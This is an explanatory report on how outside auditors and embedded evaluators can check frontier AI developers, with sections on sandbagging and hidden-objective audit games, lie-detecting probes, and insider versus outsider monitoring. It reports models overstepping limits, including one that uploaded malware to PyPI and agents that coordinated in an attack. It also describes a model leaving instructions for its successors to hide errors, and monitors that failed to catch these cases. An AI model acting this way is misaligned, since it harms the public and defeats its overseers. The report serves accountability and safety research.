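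Techzine's *Anthropic unveils audit agents to detect AI misalignment* reported that four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and that three found it by methods that included interpreting activations, manipulating prompts and analysing the fine-tuning data. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model on the developer's servers) failed. Since only one team failed, the other three must all have had more than API access.

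This result is only weak evidence that access was decisive. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the API team. The teams may also have differed in skill. And since the successful teams had both weights and training data, their success doesn't show which of the two an auditor needs. The game shows that people with deep access can uncover a concealed objective and that a team with only an API can miss it, but it can't be used to estimate a success rate for either level of access.

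The teams in that game also had no harmless models to accuse by mistake. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere included some in a later game, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging is when a model hides how capable it is. A red team prepared two models that sandbagged and three harmless ones with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people spent up to 160 person-hours trying to tell them apart. Although they could read the models' activations as well as their outputs, they identified only one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three harmless models.

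The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to bring out its full ability. But this training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Permission to train was therefore more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. The red team had trained the models to fool evaluators, as a dishonest developer might, so accidental sandbagging could be easier to find.

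AI agents can replay such games, but people can't once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, across 56 models. They had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied fragments of text, had the target model continue them outside the usual chat format, and gave the agent the results.

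Tools that read the model's internals helped less. On models that had only basic training in concealment and had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, these tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training in concealment, they made the agent slightly worse. The agent often had the evidence but didn't use it. One tool revealed that a model was representing the format of programming-contest problems, a strong clue that it was cheating on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. In the terms used earlier, the tools increased coverage without increasing detection. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable investigator might do better.

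The black-box tools that did best in AuditBench require more access than an ordinary chat window provides. Auditors would still need the developer's cooperation to use them, so the results don't show that Google was right in 2021. But a developer could provide this access without revealing any weights, and it may be more useful for finding hidden behaviours than activations that the auditor doesn't know how to use.

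### Replacing access with data and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor could make up for limited access with other resources. They varied how much of the model the auditor sees, how much data she collects from it, and how much computing power she has for the analysis. For each combination, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out the audit and recorded how well it did.

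They then drew curves joining combinations that gave equally good audits, like contour lines on a map. If the same curve joins deep access and little data to shallow access and plenty of data, the auditor can substitute one resource for the other. If extra data never moves her to a better curve, it can't make up for missing access. They did this for three audit tasks and got quite different results.

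To measure unfairness, the probe estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for this and gave the probe between 4 and 100 responses at a time. Collecting more responses reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for the larger probes. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference is a property of the model's outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them to estimate two averages.

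**Catching a dishonest developer.** The auditor asks how a model responds to one input, and the developer may secretly report its response to another. An insurer might report how its model treated a different applicant. The probe's score is how often it would rank a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe also saw the raw number behind the prediction, by another 0.06 with the model's last internal layer, and by 0.05 with its first. The middle layer added almost nothing. More data helped only probes that saw more than the prediction, and only up to about 100 queries per model.

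**Detecting lies.** The last task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe had to recognise when a model, following an instruction to deceive, gave a false answer to a question it could otherwise answer correctly. With 3,000 example conversations but no access to the model's internals, the probe scored 0.90 on average. It scored 0.92 with 100 conversations and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and that layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Thirty times as much data therefore nearly made up for the missing internal layer, and for one model, Mistral, it could make up for it completely.

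These probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, such as claiming not to know something when a user seems dangerous. Their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and all the data. More data or deeper access sometimes made them worse, perhaps because they had learned to detect instructions to lie rather than lying itself. An auditor of a frontier model wouldn't know in advance what kind of lie to expect.

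If one resource can replace another, the auditor and the developer can negotiate over access. A developer that refuses to show its model's internals could offer far more queries instead, and an auditor checking for fairness might lose nothing by accepting. But she would lose a great deal if she suspected the developer of manipulating the evidence, because extra queries would then be worthless without some view of the internals. Deeper access therefore seems most valuable when the auditor has least reason to trust the developer, which is probably also when the developer is least willing to grant it.

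Goyal and colleagues' numbers may not apply to frontier developers. Two of the three tasks used tiny models with five inputs each, and all the probes were small. A better method might achieve more with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues also did not vary access to weights, training data or company records, so their results don't show how many extra queries would make up for a missing incident report. Probably no number of queries would reveal whether managers overruled a safety team.

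### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues base the access an auditor needs on what the auditor wants to be able to conclude. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which combines access to models with access to the company.

| Level | Typical engagement | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months, with black-box access to versions of one system and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; systems the company didn't mention; any deliberate concealment |
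| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months, with some access to internals, sample logs, safety documents and interviews across several teams | The company's tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years, with white-box access to all models and authority to examine any decision | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring tools themselves; tampered hardware |
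| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous, with several independent audit teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1 she largely accepts what the company tells her. At AAL-2 she relies mostly on evidence she gathers herself, but assumes that her samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her. At AAL-3 she has access by default to everything the company does. AAL-4 is for cases where even determined, well-funded cheating must fail. Brundage and colleagues think it could one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

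A favourable AAL-1 report is easy to misread because it covers only one of the developer's systems. For example, auditors examining ChatGPT at AAL-1 in June 2026 would have had no reason to look at the agents that were leaving one another messages on OpenAI's research network. At the higher levels, auditors also account for the company's computing power. If the projects they know about used much less than the total, the company may have a model it hasn't told them about.

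Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for companies that spend billions on computing power, so cost is probably a smaller obstacle than feasibility. In January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable, AAL-2 needed better ways to protect trade secrets, and the two highest levels were at least a year away even with heavy investment. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

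### Protecting the developer's secrets

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues warn that even output probabilities can reveal a model's size and something of its architecture, and that someone with white-box access might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. If an evaluator finds a way around a model's safeguards, attackers would want it too. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally pass ideas between them. Training data can contain personal information. Supervising visitors takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

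Most of these objections are reasons to control access rather than refuse it. For example, a developer can let auditors run their analyses on its own servers through a special API, so that they can use many white-box techniques without holding the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. An auditor could still reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal values, so someone has to settle disputes about particular requests.

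Auditors can also work at the company, in a supervised room or on its devices. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, where a leak could be at least as serious as one at an AI company. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", who see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Contracts and professional penalties can deter leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to competitors, because competitors regularly recruit them.

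A more ambitious technical method is the secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer chip. An auditor could run tests there on a developer's model without revealing the tests to the developer or the model to the auditor. This would protect the auditor too, since a developer that never sees the tests can't train its model to pass them. The non-profit OpenMined has tried the approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues. Enclaves also require everyone to be online at the same time. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large models.

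Security is a weaker reason to withhold many company records than to withhold model weights. Minutes showing who approved a release could embarrass a company, but they would not help a competitor copy its model, and the company can black out technical details. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

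None of these methods guarantees that the developer has given the auditor the right material. An enclave would protect a weaker substitute model just as well as the real one. At AAL-2, auditors would therefore compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the model they examined with those of the model customers use. The comparison is harder for a model that only the company's staff use, because it has no public version.

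## Which monitoring tasks depend on insider knowledge

Even if a developer gave an outside auditor its models' internals, its training data and every company record, employees would still know things she didn't. How much this would limit her depends on what she was checking and which kind of "insider knowledge" she lacked, since people use the phrase for at least four different advantages.

### Four advantages that employees have

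The simplest advantage insiders have is permission. An employee can read a log or query an unreleased model because the company has given her an account, and the company could give an outsider the same account within a day.

Employees also know how to interpret the records. They may know that a certain test often fails for boring reasons, or that one team marks work as finished before anyone has checked it. Outsiders can learn such things in weeks or months, and they sometimes start with better general skills than the staff. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. METR knew less about Anthropic than the staff did,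 but perhaps more about surveys of this kind. Its original review (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no, and criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions.

Staff also know things that nobody has written down, such as which colleague doubts a result or which question annoyed a manager. An outsider can learn these only from the staff. A company can permit interviews, but it can't make a nervous employee volunteer an awkward fact. Interviews are most useful when the interviewer doesn't know what to ask, because employees "tell you what you're missing", as Von Arx told NPR.

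Finally, employees are there all the time. In its February risk report, Anthropic listed informal monitoring during ordinary internal use among its safeguards, presumably because people who work with a model every day may notice when it starts behaving oddly. A company can give outsiders desks too, but probably not many. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicted that METR's six-person team at Anthropic would spend most of its capacity just keeping up with the documents. Software with a standing connection can monitor more logs than visitors can, but it won't pick up informal conversations between employees.

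A person can have some of these advantages without the others. A new employee is present and has access but may not understand what she sees. Someone who left the company last month can no longer open the records, despite understanding them very well.

### Eight monitoring tasks

The table assumes an outsider who can read every file and run every model but hasn't spoken to any of the staff.

| Task | Evidence needed | Who holds it | What the outsider would still miss |
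| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing dangerous capabilities | The model without its safeguards, computing power and past test results | The developer, plus subject experts elsewhere | Unwritten tricks for getting the best out of the model |
| Testing alignment | The model, its reasoning and transcripts of its behaviour in real use | The developer | Odd behaviour that staff noticed in passing and didn't report |
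| Checking what training rewarded | Training tasks, scoring code, checkpoints and records of changes during the run | The training teams | Why staff made each change, and which problems they already suspected |
| Reviewing internal deployment | A full list of internal models and agents, with their permissions and logs | Many teams, each with a part | Unofficial uses, and how carefully people check the agents' work |
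| Checking that monitoring covers all activity | Records of everything the agents did and everything the monitors examined | Infrastructure and security teams | Activity that left no record |
| Discovering incidents | Transcripts, network logs, alerts and complaints | The developer, its contractors and the victims | Suspicions that nobody followed up, and evidence that only the victims have |
| Verifying that a safety policy was followed | The policy, test results, approvals and live settings | Safety, legal and product teams | Spoken exceptions, and whether approvers read what they approved |
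| Detecting pressure to cut corners | Accounts of what managers said and how staff understood it | Individual employees | Most of it |

### Testing models and their training

Testing for dangerous capabilities depends least on insider knowledge. METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR based its conclusion partly on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. An outsider could still underestimate a model, because staff who use it daily may know how to get more out of it. But staff impressions aren't always reliable, and METR cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers when surveying staff.

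Testing alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, is harder for insiders and outsiders alike. Even with the advantages of insiders, Anthropic's staff missed a serious problem in their pre-release audits. During a hacking exercise that was accidentally connected to the internet, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic admitted that its audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Its staff had never tried a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

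The staff then edited the evidence the model saw and reran it from chosen points in the transcript. Making it clearer that the environment was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, although the model became more likely to mention possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An outsider with the transcript and the model could run the same experiment, but would not know which odd behaviour staff had already seen and dismissed.

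To check what training rewarded, an auditor needs the training tasks and the code that scores the model's attempts. METR also wants investigators to be able to search the training data for earlier examples of the same misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The most thorough investigations would also include training without parts of the data to see what difference those parts make. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to work against their developers. For this, OpenAI has promised Apollo records of interventions during training and access to researchers who can provide context, as Mowshowitz describes.

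Researchers can explain why they changed a scoring rule, which an auditor may not be able to tell from the code. But they can't report a mistake they don't know they've made. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered several training mistakes, and *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses each one. In one case, the company accidentally exposed models' written reasoning to the scoring process, so training could have rewarded reasoning for looking good. A summary on the investing site Webull gives Anthropic's estimate that this affected at least 2.7% of training episodes for two models. An auditor might have found the fault without talking to anyone, by comparing the scoring code with the intended design.

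Even people with access to all the files and staff may not be able to explain a model's behavior. Anthropic's employees tried to find out where Mythos 5 got its tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence. They found examples in reinforcement learning records, but the behavior hadn't become more common as training went on, and they could not identify a definitive cause.

### Internal use and incidents

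An outsider reviewing internal deployment first has to find out what there is to review. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR examined the potential for "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them highly resistant to security measures.

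Outsiders can therefore do much of this task when companies cooperate. But METR relied on the companies to tell it which models were the most capable. An auditor with access to all of a company's files could check that, but would still struggle to find out whether engineers read an agent's code before approving it, which their colleagues would probably know.

To check that monitoring covers all activity, an auditor compares everything the agents did with everything the monitors examined. Compiling a complete record of what the agents did is difficult even for staff. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, that it had extended its offline monitoring, which checks records afterwards, to "most other forms" of internal use of frontier agents. Some use apparently remained outside it. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees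 from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. An employee who did this wouldn't know there was anything to report. An auditor could find unmonitored activity by comparing the monitoring records with records of computing power, but might need the person who started it to explain what it was for.

Anthropic's search for incidents illustrates that permission and presence help little if nobody is looking. The company began reviewing its hacking evaluations on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to a congressional letter from Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three break-ins described earlier. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff realised they had missed some runs with internet access. Those runs included a fourth break-in, from January. Staff then widened the search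 to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases of similar severity.

The evidence of the January break-in had been in Anthropic's files for about seven months. An outsider with the same files and enough computing power could have found it without knowing the company's unwritten habits. Anthropic staff came across it because they were preparing evidence for METR. The members of Congress who wrote to Anthropic, either before it disclosed the fourth case or without mentioning it, saw no sign that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

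Anthropic has since tested new offline monitors on the three original cases. They would have caught two but missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

### Policies and pressure

An auditor can often verify from files alone that a company followed its safety policy. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to block requests that could lead to chemical or biological misuse. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that the company's staff hadn't noticed the gap earlier. An auditor who compared the policy with the live settings might have found it much sooner. Interviews would probably have been less useful, because staff would have said that the safeguard was working.

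It is hard to tell from files whether the people who approved a decision reviewed what they signed. A form may carry four signatures from people who each assumed that another had read it. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, whistleblowing is probably the only way for the public and regulators to find out whether companies apply their voluntary safety standards. That seems too strong if auditors can see the records, but about right for exceptions that managers grant in conversation.

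Detecting pressure to cut corners depends most on staff cooperation. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, warned in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints, developers can easily talk themselves into cutting tests a little short to keep up with competitors. Developers who do this are unlikely to record it in meeting minutes. An auditor can look for indirect signs, such as tests that get shorter whenever a release date approaches, but these may have innocent explanations. The auditor would need someone who was there to say whether pressure was the cause.

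Frightened employees may not tell an outside monitor what they know. After the October dismissals at OpenAI, Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). He worried that the company would cut corners on safety as a result.

### An auditor who can't talk and an employee who can

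Imagine an auditor who can read every file at a developer but can't talk to anyone there, and an employee who can see only her own project's files but has lunch with colleagues from several other projects. As the developer prepares to release a model, three things go wrong. An engineer forgets to connect some internal agents to the monitoring system. The team testing the model's hacking ability runs only three weeks of a planned four-week test. And a manager asks two researchers, in person, to leave an odd result alone until after the release.

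The auditor can find the unmonitored agents by comparing logs, but the employee almost certainly can't, because even the engineer doesn't know about the mistake. The auditor can also see that the test ran a week short, but the team might have finished early. The employee, however, hears at lunch that the release date has moved. Only the employee has any chance of learning what the manager said, though she would have no evidence to show anyone who doubted her.

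The employee and the auditor would do much better together. Suppose the odd result is in one of 10,000 files, and the auditor has time to read 500, chosen at random. She has a 5% chance of finding it. A tip from the employee that it's among the 1,000 files of a particular team would prove nothing by itself, but it would raise her chance to 50%.

The comparison also depends on where people talk. If colleagues mostly use Slack, an auditor who can read every file can read their conversations too, and can search years of them in seconds. OpenAI's assessors can't read Slack, so they lack the closest substitute for being present when colleagues talk. But staff who knew an auditor was reading their messages might have sensitive conversations in person instead, which would again put the auditor at a disadvantage to the employee.

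Real employees also usually see only part of the company. The OpenAI leaders who dealt with the Artifactory crash in July didn't know about the message board their colleagues had already found.

### Must outsiders always lag behind?

The best argument that they must relies on five claims:

- Good monitoring requires knowledge that nobody has written down.
- Only people who work at the company acquire this knowledge.
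- They won't pass it on to outsiders promptly and fully.
- The company changes so quickly that whatever outsiders do learn is soon out of date.
- Insider monitors, by contrast, get the knowledge in time and use it.

If all five were true of every task, outsiders would always be slower and find less.

Unwritten knowledge is essential for detecting pressure to cut corners, and it helps an auditor judge whether approvals were genuine. But it would have added little to the search through Anthropic's transcripts. The argument from unwritten knowledge therefore doesn't hold for every monitoring task, although it could still hold for particular ones.

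Staff are, almost by definition, the first to acquire a company's unwritten knowledge. But each employee has only a small share of it, and outsiders who spend months in the building will learn some of it too.

Whether staff pass on what they know depends on their contracts and on how safe they feel doing so, and a company can change both. Anthropic's agreement with METR for the investigation of the break-ins permits employees to share confidential information. The dismissals at OpenAI probably made staff less willing to share what they know.

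Rapid change is a serious problem for annual audits. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release major models roughly every 110 days, so there would be about three releases between annual audits. Outsiders with ongoing access to the company's systems are affected much less, because they can see a recorded change as soon as the staff can.

The claim about insider monitors is the weakest, because a safety team doesn't automatically know what everyone else in the company knows. Somebody has to tell it, and at OpenAI the right people didn't hear in time. Outsiders and most of the safety team can learn an unwritten fact only after the first employee does, so whether they learn it depends on whom that employee is willing to tell. Some employees may find it easier to confide in an outsider who has no influence over their promotion.

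The argument for internal monitoring is therefore strongest when a company's staff know about a recent problem but have not written it down, and when they talk freely to internal monitors but not to external ones.

### What outsiders know that employees don't

Outsiders usually had no part in the decisions they examine, so they have less reason to defend them. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but said publicly that the evidence in the risk report didn't support it. An employee who had helped write the report might have found this harder to notice or say.

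Insiders can correct themselves. On July 30, Anthropic described its models' break-ins as closer to operational failures, but it later withdrew that judgement because it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Anthropic (2025) also asked both an internal stress-testing team and METR to review the same report on sabotage risk, and published both reviews. If developers did this regularly, the public could see what internal and external reviewers each tend to miss.

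An external monitor with no stake in a developer's earlier decisions can still have other interests. METR admitted that its need for good relations with developers had affected its judgement calls in the Frontier Risk Report. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

Some outsiders know more than a developer's staff about a particular danger. NPR reported that specialists can think of new ways to probe a model and can assess its abilities more precisely. SecureBio, for example, brought biology expertise to its short test of OpenAI's Astra. Government institutes may also draw on classified knowledge. An official with the right clearance could recognise that a model's answer about a weapon was correct when most company staff had no lawful way to check. It is hard to say how much this helps in practice, because governments have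 good reason not to publish the results.

Outsiders may also bring fresh methods. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises, published in March and October 2026, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents. A METR employee attacked Anthropic's systems, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's. Both times they found several new vulnerabilities, although the developers' staff presumably knew the systems much better.

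Rival developers can play the same role. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025, using tests they had developed in-house. The testers were insiders at their own company and outsiders at the other. A rival's tests probably miss some problems too, but not necessarily the same ones the developer's own tests miss.

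Most employees can see only one developer from the inside, while outsiders who work with several can tell whether a problem is specific to one of them. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists assessments of a Meta model in May 2026 and an OpenAI model in July, both covering sabotage and scheming. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so a developer can't easily dismiss its own case as a one-off. Staff can also use news from another company to decide where to look. For example, Anthropic searched for break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed one.

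But developers limit these comparisons. The companies in METR's review could withdraw without the public finding out, and could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR also tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. In October 2026, developers and evaluators were discussing a rule that would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The rule would help protect trade secrets, but it would make evaluators less likely to notice that two companies had made the same mistake.

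## Outside assessors working inside the companies

Embedding is meant to give outside assessors the same access as employees without making them employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports embedding by arguing that outsiders who tested only the final version of a model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development.

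### The September pledges

Developers had given outsiders access before, but in September 2026 they promised far more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to pace the development of the most advanced AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic pledged to give these evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same pledge on September 12, according to Mowshowitz. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the companies' commitments covered training, evaluation and deployment.

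The term "employee-level" is imprecise. An accountant and a researcher at OpenAI are both employees, but probably only the researcher can open the records of a training run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a clearer standard that METR proposed in October. Under that standard, outsiders running independent experiments would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. Such an employee can also ask colleagues questions without anyone's permission.

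### METR's review of four companies

The Frontier Risk Report came out in May, before anyone had made these pledges. METR conducted the assessment between February 16 and March 16, 2026, mostly using models and information that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied. The assessment was therefore less embedded than later exercises, but it covered more companies.

Outside evaluators had usually assessed one model shortly before its release. METR instead assessed whole companies, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a release was coming.

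After examining the models and information, METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. Under some earlier arrangements, METR needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation.

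METR organised its evidence around three things agents would need to start a rogue deployment: the ability to take harmful actions (means), some tendency to attempt them (motive), and safeguards weak enough for the attempt to succeed (opportunity). A company could reduce the risk by removing any one of these. METR already considered small rogue deployments plausible and expected them to become substantially more robust in the following months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

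METR published the report on May 19. By May 26, OpenAI's agents were already getting onto the internet. The agents don't neatly fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, since OpenAI had started the training runs itself, but METR had clearly been looking at the right kind of danger. But METR judged what agents could do at four companies, and nobody could have used its report to find a particular group of agents at one of them.

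Most of the report's limitations concern candour. Companies could withdraw without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left. A company with an embarrassing private report would have had the most reason to leave.

METR also flagged redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed several interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and the report doesn't mark where. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting such cuts, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. It disclosed all this itself and wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Readers can therefore put reasonable trust in the report's conclusions, but they can't assume a problem doesn't exist because the report doesn't mention it.

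### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate on site. They initially had two days, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Goyal and colleagues call it the only external investigation of the attack. No law required the investigation, and the attack did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines a critical safety incident narrowly.

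METR published the findings on August 26, about seven weeks after the attack began. Around 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

Three people could not have read all this in six days on site. Working eight hours a day, each would have had to read about eight messages or files a minute without stopping. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report describes as having much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

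More time would have helped with the reading. But Greenblatt also noted that researchers lack good ways to understand what a group of AI agents is doing and why, and more time might not have helped with that. OpenAI's own staff presumably had the same difficulty, so the outsiders may not have been far behind them on this part of the task.

The terms of the investigation caused more avoidable problems. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they had to infer motives from records of what the agents wrote and did. They could not test their explanation by rerunning the model with altered evidence, as Anthropic's staff did after the PyPI incident.

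Agreeing on seven questions in advance may have kept the short investigation focused, but it required the researchers to know beforehand what they needed to ask. The questions left out the June decision to let the hacking test continue. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report. As a result, the public learned a good deal about the agents' behaviour but little from independent investigators about OpenAI's own conduct.

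### The four OpenAI pilots

On November 16, OpenAI announced a more ambitious arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as the assessors. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and Transluce is a non-profit lab that investigates how models behave.

The table compares their terms. A dash marks a term that is unclear. The assessor may still have one, since OpenAI's general protocols cover attestation, disputes and publication.

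| Term | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Four months | — | — | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a planned assessment of monitoring | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
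| Models | Selected public and unreleased models, with training checkpoints | "Deep access" to internal models | Checkpoints from the chosen run | A handful, including at least one that is internal-only |
| Contact with OpenAI's staff | Approved employees; Apollo can suggest others | — | — | Not mentioned in its published terms |
| Payment | — | — | None, under METR's usual policy | None, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace |
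| Redaction | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | — | — | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Attestation | Needed to publish what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | — | — | — |
| Route for disputes | — | — | — | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and a board committee |

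**Apollo Research** will send six people. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods developers use to align and control them or their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One reason for concern is that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to OpenAI findings described in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

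Apollo and OpenAI have turned the question into four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that if a model did reason about it, someone could detect that reasoning. Apollo will investigate whether each claim is true and will publish one report on the first claim and another on the other three.

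This method makes clear to both sides what would count as a failure. A single well-documented attempt at subversion inside OpenAI would refute the third claim. But if Apollo finds no attempt, its conclusion is limited by how much of OpenAI's internal use it can see. Its access covers only agreed models and periods, so it could miss a model outside the agreement that is subverting its controls. OpenAI may also withhold information for security reasons, to protect its intellectual property, or because providing it is technically infeasible. It has promised not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo may find it hard to check that promise for documents it has never seen.

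The attestation rule limits what Apollo can publish. Suppose an approved engineer tells an assessor that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the assessor then finds the gap in the logs, she has established it independently and can report it, subject to redactions. If OpenAI has no such logs, she must ask the company to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI refuses, the public will learn that it declined to confirm something and how this limited Apollo's conclusions, but not that the monitor was off.

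That is still better than saying nothing, because readers would know to be cautious. Apollo calls its right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". The rule also has a reasonable purpose, since an employee can be mistaken or repeat a rumour. But it gives OpenAI the most influence over the unwritten knowledge that embedding is supposed to help outsiders obtain.

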